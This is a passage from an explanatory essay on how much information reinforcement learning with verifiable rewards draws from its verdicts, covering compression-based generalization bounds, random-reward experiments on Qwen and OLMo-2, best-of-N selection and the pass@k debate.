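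With the two-digit secrets, by contrast, the training method failed to use most of the information in the verdicts. The model made 1,536 guesses at each code that appeared 64 times in the training data, and up to ten were right. A single right guess identifies the code completely, so the verdicts contained all of its 6.6 bits. Yet even for the code guessed correctly ten times, the number of bits needed to encode it fell by only about half a bit and remained above 6.6.

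These tests used one model with half a billion parameters and two artificial tasks. Tan and colleagues expect that GRPO could store more if the model often produced the content to be stored, as it did with the additions.

### Why a short update carries a guarantee

A model that scores well on its training problems may just have adapted to those problems. A short update allows little adaptation of this kind.

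Fix a way of encoding updates before looking at any problems. At most 2ᶜ different updates have a code of exactly C bits. Take any one of them and test it on m randomly drawn problems. The chance that its score exceeds its true pass rate by more than t is at most e^(−2mt²), a standard result known as Hoeffding's inequality. The chance that this happens to any of the 2ᶜ updates is then at most 2ᶜ times as large. Setting that product equal to a small probability δ gives

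t = √[(C ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2m)]

With probability 1 − δ, no update of that length has a measured pass rate more than t above its true pass rate, regardless of how the training chose among them. The main term of t is the earlier limit on selection, σ√(2I). Here σ, the spread of the average of m pass-or-fail results, is at most 1/(2√m), and I, the information used to choose one of 2ᶜ updates, is at most C ln 2 nats.

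In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a large adapter for Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. They then trained a tiny adapter to match the large one's predictions, and rounded each of the tiny adapter's 3,984 numbers to one of five values. The finished updates took up less than a kilobyte and kept 84% to 97% of the large adapter's accuracy.

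Their full bound has extra terms, because they estimated each score from 64 answers to each of 4,096 problems and because updates can have codes of different lengths. With δ = 0.05, it gives these margins:

| Subject | Training problems | Length of update | Margin below measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 7.7 points |
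| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 8.3 points |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 6.0 points |

The guaranteed accuracy was still 9 to 51 points higher than the untrained model's. The largest difference was for database queries, where the untrained model scored about 4% under strict rules for formatting answers. With a million-bit update, the margin in mathematics would be about 100 points, which would make the guarantee worthless.

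The guarantee applies only to new problems of the same kind as the training problems. It also assumes that the base model was fixed before the training problems were drawn. Some of these problems come from public collections, and if the pre-training data included them, the proof would not apply without changes. Testing the model on 4,096 fresh problems gives a stronger guarantee, with a margin of about 2.4 points at any update length by a similar formula.

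The lengths in the table are more useful here than the guarantees. They show that most of what this model learned from reinforcement learning fits into a few thousand bits. But they don't measure how hard those bits were to find. Training the large adapter took 102,400 verdicts per subject. When Zhu and colleagues trained the tiny adapter directly with reinforcement learning, the guaranteed accuracy was 15 points lower on average. A short update can be hard to find, just as a 20-digit binary string takes only 20 bits to write down but may take half a million tests to find.

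### Few bits, well aimed

Beren Millidge's *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (July 2026) proposed the explanation mentioned earlier, that a few bits are enough if they all concern the task and the base model is already close to succeeding. The pre-training data also contains the useful bits, but noise from everything else obscures them.

Millidge compares this with an effect in pre-training. When developers reduce the size of the training steps after a long run, noise falls and the model improves suddenly, within hundreds or thousands of steps. On his account, reinforcement learning also reduces the noise but concentrates the improvement on one kind of task.

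The explanation also implies that reinforcement learning can make a change only a few bits away from the base model but can't teach a model language from scratch. Millidge agrees with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that pre-training must first raise the pass rate to a useful level. Developers therefore add a stage called *mid-training*, in which the model learns from examples that resemble the later tasks.

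Several experiments support this. Supervised training stored more about its individual examples than GRPO did at the same accuracy, and it needed much larger updates to do well on GSM8K. GRPO didn't learn the secrets, which the base model rarely or never produced. Update size also gives a rough measure of how far away a skill is, which the essay doesn't provide. By that measure, school maths was about ten times farther away for Llama than for Qwen.

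One of Millidge's arguments against simply counting bits is weaker. He points out that training a model to imitate its own successful answers works less well than reinforcement learning, even though imitation provides a signal for every token. But the model wrote those tokens itself, so they contain no new information about the world. The only new information is which answers succeeded, at most one bit per answer under either method, so a correct count of bits gives no reason to expect imitation to work better.

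His claim that the improvement is confined to the rewarded task also fits poorly with some results. Training on the sail problem improved performance in every area of mathematics that Wang and colleagues tested, and slightly improved answers to science questions. Zhu and colleagues tested each of their four models on the other three subjects, and in nine of the twelve combinations even the guaranteed accuracy was higher than the untrained model's accuracy. Training on mathematics raised guaranteed accuracy in general knowledge by 25.9 points. Better formatting could account for some of these gains, since a model that learns to mark its final answer clearly will score higher on many tests.

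The rapid progress that puzzled Millidge also involves more evidence than one would expect from the number of steps. Ten steps with 1,024 answers each, as in the experiment with the sail problem, produce 10,240 verdicts. Collecting that many is fast with a language model, but would take more than a thousand years in a greenhouse that runs eight trials a year.

### Twenty-four measurements of a protein

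Protein engineering is closer to the greenhouse case, because testing how well a new protein works requires a laboratory measurement. *A computational walk to the hidden peaks of protein performance* (Billerbeck, 2021) describes a machine-learning method that needs only 24 measurements to predict which mutations will improve a protein. Biologists call this approach *low-N* protein engineering, where N is the number of measured variants.

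If 24 measurements are precise enough to rank all the variants, the ranking alone contains up to log₂(24!) ≈ 79 bits. By the earlier formula for noisy scores, the measurements supply about 80 bits if the real differences between variants are ten times as large as the measurement errors, but only 12 bits if the differences and errors are equally large.

A protein is a chain of *amino acids*, which come in 20 standard kinds. A chain of 200 amino acids has about 7.2 million variants that differ from the original in exactly two places, and identifying one of them takes about 23 bits. Precise measurements could in principle supply those 23 bits. With noisy measurements, the method would first need to narrow the 7.2 million variants down to about 4,000 by other means.

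Twenty-four tests cover about three in a million of these variants. However precise the measurements are, the no-free-lunch theorems imply that the method can predict the rest only if it starts with suitable assumptions about how related proteins behave. Its predictions also need testing, so the total is more than 24 trials.

*SESNet* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2023), a later method that also aims to engineer proteins from little data, draws more of this knowledge from outside the measurements. It combines features of a protein's sequence with features of its three-dimensional structure, so researchers don't have to learn by experiment what they can already infer about a mutation from the structure.

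## Do the gains come from the evaluations or from the model?

A model's score can rise during RLVR because the verdicts supplied information or because training brought out an ability the model already had. Researchers can tell these apart by replacing the verdicts with coin flips, which carry no information about correctness, so any improvement must then have another source.

In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues used random rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that this raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, so random rewards produced about three-quarters of that gain without any feedback on correctness. Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little under random rewards or got worse. The Qwen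 model's gain largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

### How coin flips can change a model

Suppose coin flips give four answers to the same question the rewards 1, 0, 1 and 0. GRPO makes the first and third answers more likely and the other two less likely. The opposite flips are equally probable and would push the model the opposite way, so the pushes cancel on average. Mao and colleagues prove this, but also show that the individual pushes remain. The model takes a random walk, and the answers it tends to write determine which directions it can move in. Its average behaviour can also drift, because equal and opposite changes to the weights needn't have equal and opposite effects on behaviour.

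Researchers disagree about why the walk sometimes leads to better answers. Shao and colleagues suspected *clipping*, a rule that removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than a set proportion in one update. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 50% can gain ten percentage points, while one at 1% can gain only 0.2. The model's common habits could therefore grow faster than its rare ones. For Qwen, the helpful habit would be reasoning in the style of computer code.

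In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated how large this bias can be and concluded that it provides no meaningful learning signal. They found that clipping makes a model's answers less varied, but that this alone doesn't guarantee better answers. Mao and colleagues have more direct evidence from one set of 55 runs, in which no update moved a token's probability far enough for clipping to apply. Five of the 15 runs with random rewards and groups of four answers still gained more than ten points, although none of the 15 with groups of eight did.

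Another explanation is *contamination*, the presence of test problems in a model's training data. When given 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Random rewards might then only help the model recall memorized solutions. Mingqi Wu and colleagues found that only correct rewards gave steady gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. However, Chen and colleagues report similar gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, and Mao and colleagues found some gains from random rewards on problems they had generated themselves. Contamination may inflate the MATH-500 result, but it doesn't explain every gain.

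Chen and colleagues point instead to the model's accuracy before training. If 90% of its answers are right, only one answer in twenty is both wrong and rewarded by chance. If 10% are right, the figure is nine in twenty. Random rewards should therefore do less damage to accurate models, but it is less clear why any model should improve.

### The same coin flips, two different models

Mao and colleagues tested whether the quality of the answers could be the whole explanation. They used two *checkpoints*, or saved copies, of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model. One came from the end of pre-training and the other from slightly later, 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Each checkpoint wrote four answers to each of 500 arithmetic word problems, and every answer received a coin-flip reward. The researchers then trained both checkpoints on exactly the same answers and rewards, without clipping.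 They did this 16 times, with new answers and coin flips each time, and tested the trained models on 200 other problems.

| Checkpoint that wrote the answers | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Best of 16 runs | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Pre-training | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 points |
| Pre-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 points |
| Mid-training | Pre-training | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 points |
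| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 points |

When both checkpoints trained on the same material, the same wrong answers were rewarded by chance, so the difference between them must come from the models themselves. Mao and colleagues suggest that the later checkpoint had a dormant ability that almost any training on maths answers could bring out.

The best runs were not typical. In the second row, nine of the 16 runs ended below the starting accuracy, and without the 80% run the average gain would have been 0.4 points. The researchers planned six statistical tests in advance, and only one result remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In that test, both checkpoints learned from the earlier checkpoint's answers, and the mid-training checkpoint's accuracy changed by an average of 13.6 points in either direction, compared with 1.75 for the other checkpoint.

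The scores also depend on how the scoring program extracts answers. After solving a problem, a model sometimes invented another one, and the program could then pick up a number from the invented problem. When Mao and colleagues ignored everything after the start of a new question, the pre-training checkpoint's initial accuracy was 41.5% instead of 2.5%. Training with random rewards lowered it to 29% or 21%, depending on which checkpoint had written the answers. The mid-training checkpoint rose from 14.5% to 38% or 39%. The same training still had very different effects on the two models, but the mid-training checkpoint finished slightly below the pre-training checkpoint's initial accuracy. Some of its improvement may therefore be in how it presents its answers.

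### Training on random text

Mao and colleagues also replaced each training question with random tokens, starting from a checkpoint later in mid-training that scored 20.5%. One version kept the instruction to solve the maths problem, show the reasoning and give the final answer in a set format, and the best of its 32 runs reached 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, every score during training stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

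The instruction made training change scores more, but it didn't improve them on average. With the instruction, scores changed by more than ten points in 16 of the 32 runs, but rose in only four of those, and the average score fell by 3.0 points. Without it, no run's score changed by that much, and the average fell by 0.14 points. The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the instruction's effect, because the fully random prompts also left out digits and words such as "solve" and "answer". With real arithmetic questions, the best result was 78%, but the average score fell by 6.6 points.

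### When correct rewards matter

Mao and colleagues trained 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 with correct rewards and, separately, with random ones. For the checkpoint at the end of pre-training, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. Part of the larger gain probably came from the model learning to stop after its answer, since the same checkpoint already scored 41.5% when the researchers ignored the questions it invented after answering. But random rewards rarely produced even that improvement, so the verdicts must have contributed something. Each run used 2,000 verdicts, which can supply at most 2,000 bits.

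Results with random rewards still varied widely during mid-training. Across twelve checkpoints, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded ten points at only three. With correct rewards, every run at eleven of the twelve checkpoints ended above 95%.

A model's current accuracy doesn't show how much it will gain from a given number of verdicts. Two checkpoints from earlier in pre-training both started at 3.5%. With the same number of correct rewards, one reached 5% on average and the other 31%. Each had only four runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain. If the difference is real, each bit of evaluation information can produce a larger gain as pre-training continues, well before the model's own answers improve.

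### Choosing the best run

A developer who trains several copies with random rewards and keeps the best one is using information about correctness after all. Mao and colleagues prove a limit on how much. Let V stand for the unknown facts about which answers are right, C for the collection of N trained models, and K for the number of the model that the developer picks. Then

I(V; chosen model | C) ≤ H(K | C) ≤ log₂ N

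Someone who has all N models can identify the developer's choice from the number K alone, so the choice can supply no more information than K does.

A few bits of selection can still improve accuracy by much more than a few points. Picking the best of the 16 runs in the table's second row supplies at most 4 bits, but raises accuracy from an average of 18% to 80%. Choosing between a perfect model and a useless one supplies only one bit. By the earlier guessing argument, the best of N runs can score at most N times their average, but for 16 runs averaging 18% that limit is 288%, so it rules nothing out.

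Finding the best run can also take few tests. Ten questions per run, or 160 in total, would usually have been enough to find the one with 80% accuracy. But selection can't produce a model better than the best one in the collection, and the best of 16 runs on the pre-training checkpoint's own answers reached only 9.5%.

The limit also covers only the final choice. Before these experiments, Mao and colleagues chose their settings by comparing 34 training configurations in 1,224 runs. Picking one of 34 configurations can supply up to 5.1 more bits. An experimenter who reports only the final choice therefore undercounts the information that went into the result.

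### Can training reach answers that the base model can't?

A stronger claim is that RLVR never does more than bring out what the base model could already produce. Researchers test this by giving the base model many attempts. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a question is right, averaged over all questions. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then for that question

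pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Suppose a base model solves an easy problem half the time and a hard one 1% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 25.5% and its average pass@256 is 96%. If training raises the pass rate on the easy problem to 95% but cuts the rate on the hard one to 0.01%, pass@1 rises to 47.5% and pass@256 falls to 51%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base and trained models across several model families, sizes and training algorithms. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models did better with many. The paper concludes that the base models already contained all the trained models' reasoning paths. On that view, RLVR reduces the number of attempts a model needs but doesn't expand the range of problems it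 can solve.

Lucky guesses can exaggerate the base model's abilities at large k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses will include the right one 23% of the time. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that trained models often compare more favourably with base models when the test also requires a valid chain of reasoning.

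They also describe errors in the other direction. In some reports, the trained model gets more attempts than the base model, and several well-known gains shrink or disappear when both get the same number. Some gains may also come from trained models answering more often. In one comparison, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model left 1,136 factual questions unanswered, while a model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning left 103. On the questions both attempted, the trained model was less accurate (10.0% against 12.5%).

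### The invisible leash

In 2025, Fang Wu and colleagues offered a theoretical reason for the limits of RLVR, which they called the "invisible leash". As with the very rare designs discussed earlier, training can't reward a correct answer that the model never samples, and it moves probability toward the correct answers that the model does sample. According to Tu and colleagues, the theory suggests that training tends to remove more correct answers from the model's reach than it adds.

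How much the model limits the gains depends on what counts as within its reach. Language models normally give every possible text some probability, so whether an answer is within reach depends on the number of attempts. A problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts on average will appear unsolvable in 77% of tests with 256 attempts. The set of answers within reach can also change during training. In the earlier example of ten rounds of best-of-4, each round made better designs common enough for the next round to find them.

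Experiments with longer training support this second possibility. Tu and colleagues describe ProRL, a 2025 project that combined prolonged training with periodic resets and a penalty on distribution shift. It reported solutions that sampling from the base model did not reach, with the largest gains where the base model had performed poorly. Tu and colleagues also cite work in which extra rewards for unlikely correct answers improved theorem proving when the model was allowed repeated attempts.

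Ordinary RLVR may fail to benefit from longer training because it destroys variety it needs later. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* that GRPO suppresses rare uses of words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Raising the probability of all rare tokens made matters worse because it also encouraged irrelevant words. Their method protects a rare token only if the model rates it as reasonably plausible in context and the answer containing it scored below average. With this method, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained stably for about 3,000 steps, and a 14-billion-parameter model averaged 60.17% on five maths tests, 2.66% better than earlier methods. These gains suggest that the training method causes part of the loss of variety, but they are gains in accuracy,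 so they don't show that the model can solve problems that were previously out of reach.

### The evidence from 2026

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems instead of comparing totals. After each pass through the training data, the researchers retested the model on problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable, both among maths problems like those in training and on a separate benchmark. But as training continued, the model could no longer solve a growing number of problems that it had been able to solve before. When the researchers trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

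Total pass@256 can therefore fall even when training adds new abilities, which weakens the conclusion that Yue and colleagues drew from the fall. But going from zero successes to one on a problem doesn't prove a new ability. If the base model's true pass rate on the problem is 0.2%, it fails all 256 attempts 60% of the time, and it would then solve the problem in a second set of 256 attempts 40% of the time. The gain from training is how far the trained model beats the base model's result on such a second set. The rise in total pass@256 is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on selecting problems by their earlier failures.

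*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model solves only occasionally. Its proposed training method protects the model's ability to solve these problems, which accounts for most of the method's advantage. The evidence covers one model family and two maths benchmarks, with three runs in the main comparison.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) makes the more general claim that every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss in pass@k. The formula for pass@k doesn't require this loss. For any single question, a higher pass rate raises pass@k for every k, so a model that improved on all questions would have a higher pass@k at every k. Pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls at large k only if training raises the pass rate on some questions and lowers it on others. Whether training always does this depends on the method and the model.

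Another 2026 study, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, examined the internal representations of trained models. It concludes that RLVR improves behaviour by changing the final choice of output and leaves the representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. This fits the view that training makes better use of existing abilities, at least for arithmetic.

Both pass@1 and pass@256 can rise if the model gets help. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses repeated sampling to find problems near or beyond the base model's limit, has a teacher provide guidance on them, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model has picked up. Both measures improved for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. However, the teacher's guidance adds information beyond the right-or-wrong scores, so counting only the bits in those scores would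 leave out what may have been the most important information.

These results are all consistent with the ceiling on evaluation information, because that ceiling doesn't limit rarity or score gain. Pass@k measures how often a model succeeds, so it can't be used to determine how much of that success came from the verdicts. Comparing correct rewards with random ones tests this more directly.

### From automatic checkers to real trials

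Nearly all of these experiments used maths or programming problems, which a computer can check very quickly. Even if RLVR only reduces the number of attempts needed, that would be far more useful where few attempts are possible. If a generator proposes a design once in 256 tries, and nobody can recognise it without a trial, finding it would take 32 years in a greenhouse that runs eight trials a year. If the generator proposed that design first, it would be found in the first round. But RLVR normally needs thousands of evaluations to make that change, and collecting them in the greenhouse would take centuries.

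Training with random rewards needs no trials, so one could train many copies and use the few available trials to choose among them. The experiments with OLMo-2 give limited reason to expect this to work, since the average run often got worse and the good runs appeared only in models that were ready for the task. OLMo-2's mid-training data included problems similar to the test problems, while a generator of greenhouse schedules may have been trained on far less material relevant to its task.

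Better reasoning can replace feedback only where known facts already determine the answer, as in maths. Random rewards might help a model use what it knows about plants, but they can't show how an untested variety reacts to heat.

Having few trials would also make the loss of rare answers hard to detect. Researchers discovered this loss in language models by checking hundreds of attempts at each problem. An experimenter with eight trials a year could see the average result improve without learning that training had made the best designs less likely.
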